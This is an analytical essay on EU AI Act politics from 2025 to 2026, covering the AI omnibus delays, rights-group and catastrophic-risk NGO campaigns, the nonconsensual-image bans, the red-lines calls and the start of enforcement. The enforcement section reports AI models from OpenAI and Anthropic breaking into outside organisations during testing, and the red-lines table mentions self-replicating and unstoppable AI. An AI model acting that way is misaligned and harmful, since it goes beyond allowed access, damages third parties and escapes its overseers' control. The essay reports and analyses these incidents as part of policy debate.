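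When the Commission announced its enforcement team in July 2026, it still included "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks it would supervise, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as McNeil reported. But a press statement is weak evidence of how officials spend their time, and the Code's compulsory list still leaves out fundamental rights.

American technology executives may be another source of the Commission's ideas about advanced AI. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission relies on these executives' views. They cite Ursula von der Leyen's remarks on artificial general intelligence, which more than 200 scientists and scholars asked her to retract. They also cite a plan in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap towards such intelligence, and a strategy that encourages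 organisations to consider AI first when they make decisions.

In this account, the Commission promotes AI because it believes the technology will become very powerful. But an official who fears a catastrophe may share the executives' forecast and still want stricter rules, so a mention of superintelligence in a Commission document does not show who influenced it.

The AI Office's requests to developers, its evaluations and the cases it declines to pursue would provide better evidence. If the Office set aside well-documented complaints about discrimination by a widely used model while investigating much weaker reports about loss of control, that would support the concern about its priorities. An outsider would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the Office interpreting Article 3(65) to mean that bias is not a systemic risk.

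## July 2025 to December 2026: the AI omnibus and first enforcement

The AI Office could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026. NGOs in Brussels spent most of the preceding year defending the AI Act against governments and companies that wanted to postpone its high-risk rules, which had not yet begun to apply.

### The letter of 9 July 2025

In June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, suggested that the EU "stop the clock" on implementing the AI Act. The Commission seemed to rule this out in early July, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

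The promise did not reassure the NGOs. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, told three commissioners that they opposed any delay or reopening. They wanted the Commission to concentrate on enforcing the Act, to set up the Advisory Forum, and to assess the effects of any change and consult the public before proposing it. They also regretted that the Commission had recently withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI.

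Some companies argued that they could not prepare because the technical standards for the Act were late. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay. That is a good answer to the large companies that help write the standards, but a weaker one to a small software firm that had no part in drafting them and would have to comply with the Act without them.

The signatories also distrusted promises of limited change. Earlier that year the Commission had proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, to simplify the rules on corporate sustainability. The signatories thought it had greatly weakened those rules, and the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it.

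EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC signed the letter, as did The Future Society. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations did not. The letter's only mention of general-purpose models was a complaint about industry's influence on the Code of Practice, which the Commission published the next day.

The Centre for Future Generations did not sign, but its *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), published that autumn, called the omnibus packages "a battleground for Europe's digital future" and complained that the EU's digital laws had come under threat just as the Commission was starting to enforce them.

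Some rights campaigners doubted that the Act was the right thing to fight for. In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, Rodelli and Chander (2025) pointed out that Austria had used facial recognition to track climate activists and that Hungary had legalised it at Pride marches. They blamed the Act's exceptions for such abuses, and objected to the Commission's plans to spend far more on borders and defence. "This is not a fight for the best version of the AI Act," they wrote. They still wanted to resist cuts to the Act's protections, but it was awkward to defend a law that permitted much of what they opposed.

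### What the omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, four months after its spokesperson had ruled out a pause. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the Parliament regretted the retreat. A companion proposal, the Data Omnibus, would loosen privacy law.

The Council's position dates from 13 March 2026 and the report of the Parliament's committees from 18 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The talks that followed broke down at first, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June, and the law entered into force in July.

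| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Machinery law takes over from the Act's own high-risk rules |
| Systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | Providers must still register them, but the public entry no longer gives the reasons or the countries of sale |
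| Staff training in AI | Companies must support it, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
| Companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover | They get simpler paperwork, previously reserved for smaller firms |
| Intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse images | New bans apply from 2 December 2026 |

The most detailed criticism is EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, ECNL and four other organisations. They wanted the Parliament to reject the law. One of their main objections was that the delay could become permanent for some products, because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect.

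A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 may never have to check its data for bias or document how the system works, unless it substantially modifies the product. A competitor that starts selling almost the same software in January 2028 must do both. This gives companies a reason to rush high-risk software onto the market before the deadline. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some of the most sensitive applications could stay outside the rules for good. Systems already on the market by then that public authorities use, such as a city's software for detecting benefit fraud, must comply eventually, but not until 2 August 2030.

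The rights groups had the most success on registration. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement for providers to list in a public database the systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* argued that the public would no longer know which companies had exempted themselves, and that responsible companies would lose business to less careful ones. The Parliament and the Council both restored the requirement in their negotiating positions.

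They also shortened the database entry. A Belgian NGO might learn from it that a company considers its CV-ranking software exempt, but not why, or whether the company sells the software in Belgium. The authorities can still ask the company for its documentation, so the lost detail matters more to outsiders than to regulators.

The change for machinery is harder to judge. Machinery law covers physical dangers, such as a robot arm that hits someone, while the rights groups also worried about software that sets the pace of work or monitors employees. The omnibus adds that software used only for purposes such as efficiency or quality control is not a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health or safety. EDRi and its partners feared that companies would claim their products served only those purposes. The gap in protection may be smaller than they suggest, because the Act separately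 lists software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk.

Another change exposed a conflict between the rights groups' aims of detecting discrimination and protecting sensitive data. The omnibus makes it easier for companies to process data such as people's ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. Checking whether a model treats an ethnic minority worse often requires knowing who belongs to that minority. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepts that detecting bias matters but warns against making such data a normal part of AI development. The law requires companies to show that the data is necessary, to protect it and to delete it afterwards. The coalition was especially uneasy about letting companies process such data for systems that are not high-risk, because few other duties in the Act apply to those systems.

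Organisations that use high-risk systems must still assess the effect on fundamental rights, though they may reuse parts of a data protection assessment. A benefits office that has checked how it stores claimants' data could consider the assessment finished without checking whether the software wrongly cuts off poor families.

The omnibus reduced the independence of equality bodies and other public watchdogs by making them obtain companies' documents through market surveillance authorities, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The coalition expected this change to slow investigations of police and migration software.

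The change to the rule on staff training was less clearly a loss than some others. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *AI Act changes* that critics had found the old rule too vague. The coalition answered that people who run welfare or policing software need training to challenge its output.

The coalition cared about the precedent as much as about any single change. If companies can reopen a law before it applies, they get a second chance to win what they lost in the original negotiation. The day before the Parliament's vote, Liberties warned that approval would help the technology industry to weaken other digital laws, and it planned to turn next to the Data Omnibus. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission for proposing substantial changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

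### The ban on fake intimate images

The omnibus also extended the Act's list of bans, as rights groups had been trying to do since 2021. In February 2026, children's organisations including the 5Rights Foundation asked the Parliament to ban "nudifying" tools, which turn a photo of a real person into a fake nude. Their letter, published by Eurochild (2026), proposed amendments to the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the fines.

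Lawmakers adopted two bans, one on intimate images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse images. The bans cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards if the provider could reasonably foresee that they would produce it repeatedly. Businesses that deliberately use a system to produce such material also break the law.

An image generator that produces a fake nude of a colleague in response to an ordinary request would therefore probably be illegal. The outcome is less clear if someone downloads an open-source model, spends days removing its safeguards and then makes the same image. EDRi and its partners thought the model's developer should not be liable merely because such misuse is technically possible. The condition that the result be foreseeable and reproducible partly addresses their concern, but much depends on how regulators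 interpret it.

They also objected that the ban relied on vague ideas of intimacy and on whether a person or body part was identifiable, when the real issue for adults was consent. They feared companies would respond by removing lawful material, including sexual health information and the work of consenting adults.

EDRi and Access Now's caution is compatible with their October 2022 request for strict duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. A duty to test a model requires the developer to take care, whereas a ban can make the developer responsible for the result, even though people who publish open-source software have little control over how others use it.

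The coalition also objected to the procedure. The Act already had a regular review through which the Commission could propose new bans, with time to consult the people affected. Supporters of the new bans could answer that victims should not have to wait for that review. The coalition also had reason to be impatient, because police and border agencies could still use emotion recognition and European companies could still export systems that were illegal at home. It accused lawmakers of a "selective recognition of harms".

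### The letters of April 2026

On 8 April, before the trilogue, 32 organisations and two individuals wrote to the negotiators, alarmed by the Parliament's plan to remove a section of the AI Act's first annex. That section makes AI in products such as medical devices and toys subject to the Act's high-risk rules. The European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE) published the letter as *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

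The signatories included doctors, hospitals, consumer groups and product-testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV association. The testing bodies may have had a commercial interest in stricter checks, but the doctors and consumer groups did not. The signatories argued that existing medical law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, although AI increasingly influences diagnosis and treatment. The EU would have to amend about a dozen product laws to replace what it had removed, which would do little to simplify the rules.

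The final law removed only machinery, so the signatories got most of what they wanted. The letter's contribution is uncertain because the Council's position had not included the Parliament's change.

On 15 April EDRi and 40 other organisations went further and asked the EU institutions to reject the omnibus. They complained that the Commission had not assessed its effects, and that all three institutions would leave people without timely protection from systems such as biometric identification. BEUC did not sign. In its position paper, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it doubted that the proposal would make European companies more competitive but welcomed additional powers for the AI Office, which would have been lost if the whole law had been rejected.

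| Organisation | 9 July 2025: no delay or reopening | 8 April 2026: keep the product rules | 15 April 2026: reject the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Access Now | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AlgorithmWatch | Signed | – | Signed |
| BEUC | Signed | Signed | – |
| The Future Society | Signed | – | – |
| Pour Demain | – | Signed | – |
| FLI | – | – | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | – | – | – |

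AlgorithmWatch did not sign the milder letter of 8 April but signed the tougher one a week later, so a single absence proves little. The absences of the four catastrophic-risk groups form more of a pattern, since none of the three letters had more than one of them as a signatory.

Support also came from the United States. In EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026), dated 17 April, American organisations warned that simplification had given the Trump administration another argument against European law instead of appeasing it.

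### What the catastrophic-risk groups defended

FLI, The Future Society and Pour Demain do not appear to have published detailed position papers on the omnibus, although they may have spoken to negotiators privately. The best evidence of their priorities is therefore what they signed and what else they worked on.

Two of the groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, defended the high-risk rules. In July 2025 The Future Society signed a statement covering the whole Act. In April 2026 Pour Demain signed one about medical devices and toys, which have little to do with the most capable models. Neither group asked for stronger rules on general-purpose AI in return.

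But their own projects, such as The Future Society's memo on "state of the art" and Pour Demain's work on the Code of Practice, were mostly about those models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported on the omnibus in its newsletter, but the legal analysis that Eliška Andrš, a policy researcher at the institute, wrote for *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* was about enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models.

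This division of effort probably reflects what each set of groups stood to lose. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties that rights and consumer groups had spent five years trying to strengthen. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's proposal would expand what the AI Office supervises.

According to Slaughter and May, the Office would have sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office would oversee a chatbot from the company that trained the model, while a national authority would still oversee a recruitment tool that a Belgian start-up built on the same model. The proposal would also make the Office responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

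BEUC, a consumer group, supported these powers for the AI Office because they could improve monitoring and make responsibilities clearer. The office was also the institution that mattered most to the catastrophic-risk groups. A stronger AI Office was little compensation for Access Now or EDRi, since police software and most welfare software would remain outside its control.

### Two campaigns for "red lines"

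During the same months, The Future Society was helping to run an international campaign for AI "red lines", one of the rights groups' favourite terms. It launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 with the French Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to the launch notice, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations supported the call. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations.

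The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It gave examples of AI uses and behaviours that governments could forbid, but did not endorse a fixed list. Few of these examples overlap with the rights groups' 2021 demands.

| Practice | Rights groups' demands, 2021 | Examples in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban | Ban |
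| Surveillance | Ban on remote biometric identification in public places | Ban on mass surveillance |
| Emotion recognition, crime prediction, profiling of migrants | Ban, or strict limits in the case of migrants | Not included |
| Lethal autonomous weapons, and AI control of nuclear launches | Not included | Ban |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Not included | Ban |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission | Not included | Ban |
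| AI that nobody can switch off after losing control of it | Not included | Ban |

The Global Call's examples include some form of all three items that Metzinger recalled from his unsuccessful list of red lines. The rights groups' 2021 demands included only one of them, social scoring.

The agreement on surveillance is weaker than it appears. The organisers say that all 193 UNESCO member states have already accepted a ban on mass surveillance, in a 2021 recommendation. Hungary's decision to allow facial recognition at Pride marches shows how little such a recommendation may restrain a government. The rights groups had wanted a ban that a court could enforce, without the exceptions for police.

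Surveillance also seems to have received less attention as the campaign went on. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop they held after the launch: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Mass surveillance and social scoring are not on the list. The organisers see the recurring subjects as a sign of potential agreement on what is unacceptable. The list may also reflect who attended, since governments and AI researchers took part, and governments are less likely to propose limits on their own police.

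The Global Call for AI Red Lines' list of supporting organisations had grown to more than 90 by July 2026. It includes the Centre for Future Generations, the Center for AI Safety and the protest group PauseAI, but not EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch or BEUC. FLI is not listed either, but its president, Max Tegmark, signed the call, and the call thanks FLI for comments on the text.

Some people with human-rights backgrounds did sign as individuals, including Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Beeban Kidron, who chairs the 5Rights Foundation; and the head of Reporters Without Borders. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

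As far as is known, the four large rights and consumer groups have not publicly explained why they stayed out. AlgorithmWatch had published its criticism of longtermism in the same month as the launch, and was unlikely to welcome a text that begins by saying AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". The presence of senior company staff may also have put off groups that blame those companies for weakening European law.

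Rights organisations kept using the term "red lines". ARTICLE 19 (2024) had consulted civil society, academics and international organisations for its own report on drawing them. In July 2026 Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and technology, called for prohibitions based on human rights before a UN meeting in Geneva. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026) presented red lines as a way to protect dignity and human agency. The Global Call's organisers were counting on the same meeting to advance their own version of red lines.

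### Enforcement and the summer's incidents

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, request documents, request measures to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it recalled, according to Andrš's overview in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter. McNeil adds that officials may interview company staff during an investigation. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but this does not by itself protect employees from dismissal. FLI had asked for whistleblower protection in 2021.

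The same date mattered to the rights groups. *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*, a guide to the deal by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that regulators could now also enforce the Act's bans and most of its transparency rules. An authority could act against a city's welfare software if it amounted to social scoring, but the duties for high-risk systems were still more than a year away.

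As a result, the EU began supervising the most capable models well before it supervised most of the uses rights groups had campaigned about. The AI Office's 38 additional staff widened this gap, because they were hired to monitor AI companies. Even so, models released before August 2025 had another year to comply.

Two disclosures in July made this supervision seem more urgent. OpenAI announced that its models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 31 July, the day the Commission presented its new team, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Lawmakers had set the date for enforcement two years earlier, though the press linked the team to these events.

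The incidents fell within two of the Code's compulsory risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. They gave the catastrophic-risk groups an example of actual harm to someone outside the laboratory, which they had lacked for most of the negotiations. Access Now's comparison with a phone's auto-complete is hard to defend for software that can break into a company, although such a break-in falls far short of seizing power.

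The rights groups could also cite the incidents in support of their existing position. They had argued since 2023 that companies should not decide for themselves whether their systems were dangerous, and now companies had failed to contain their own tests. But the break-ins had no direct bearing on welfare software or facial recognition, and gave EDRi no reason to regard those issues as less important.

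It is not yet clear whether either set of groups changed its demands. In November, FLI's newsletter covered both the incidents and a consultation on fundamental rights, which suggests that FLI had not dropped other parts of the Act. The omnibus papers from EDRi and its partners predate the disclosures, so they cannot show what those groups thought afterwards.

The incidents also revealed a problem with some of the catastrophic-risk groups' proposals. Anthropic's models caused damage during tests, so a duty to test models before release would not have prevented it and could create more opportunities for it. The Centre for Future Generations had asked for outside checks to begin before developers build their most capable models. That proposal suits the problem better, if the checks cover how companies isolate a model during testing.

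The Global Call's example of a red line on cyberattacks has a similar gap. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A company could comply by keeping an agent in-house and still lose control of it during a test.
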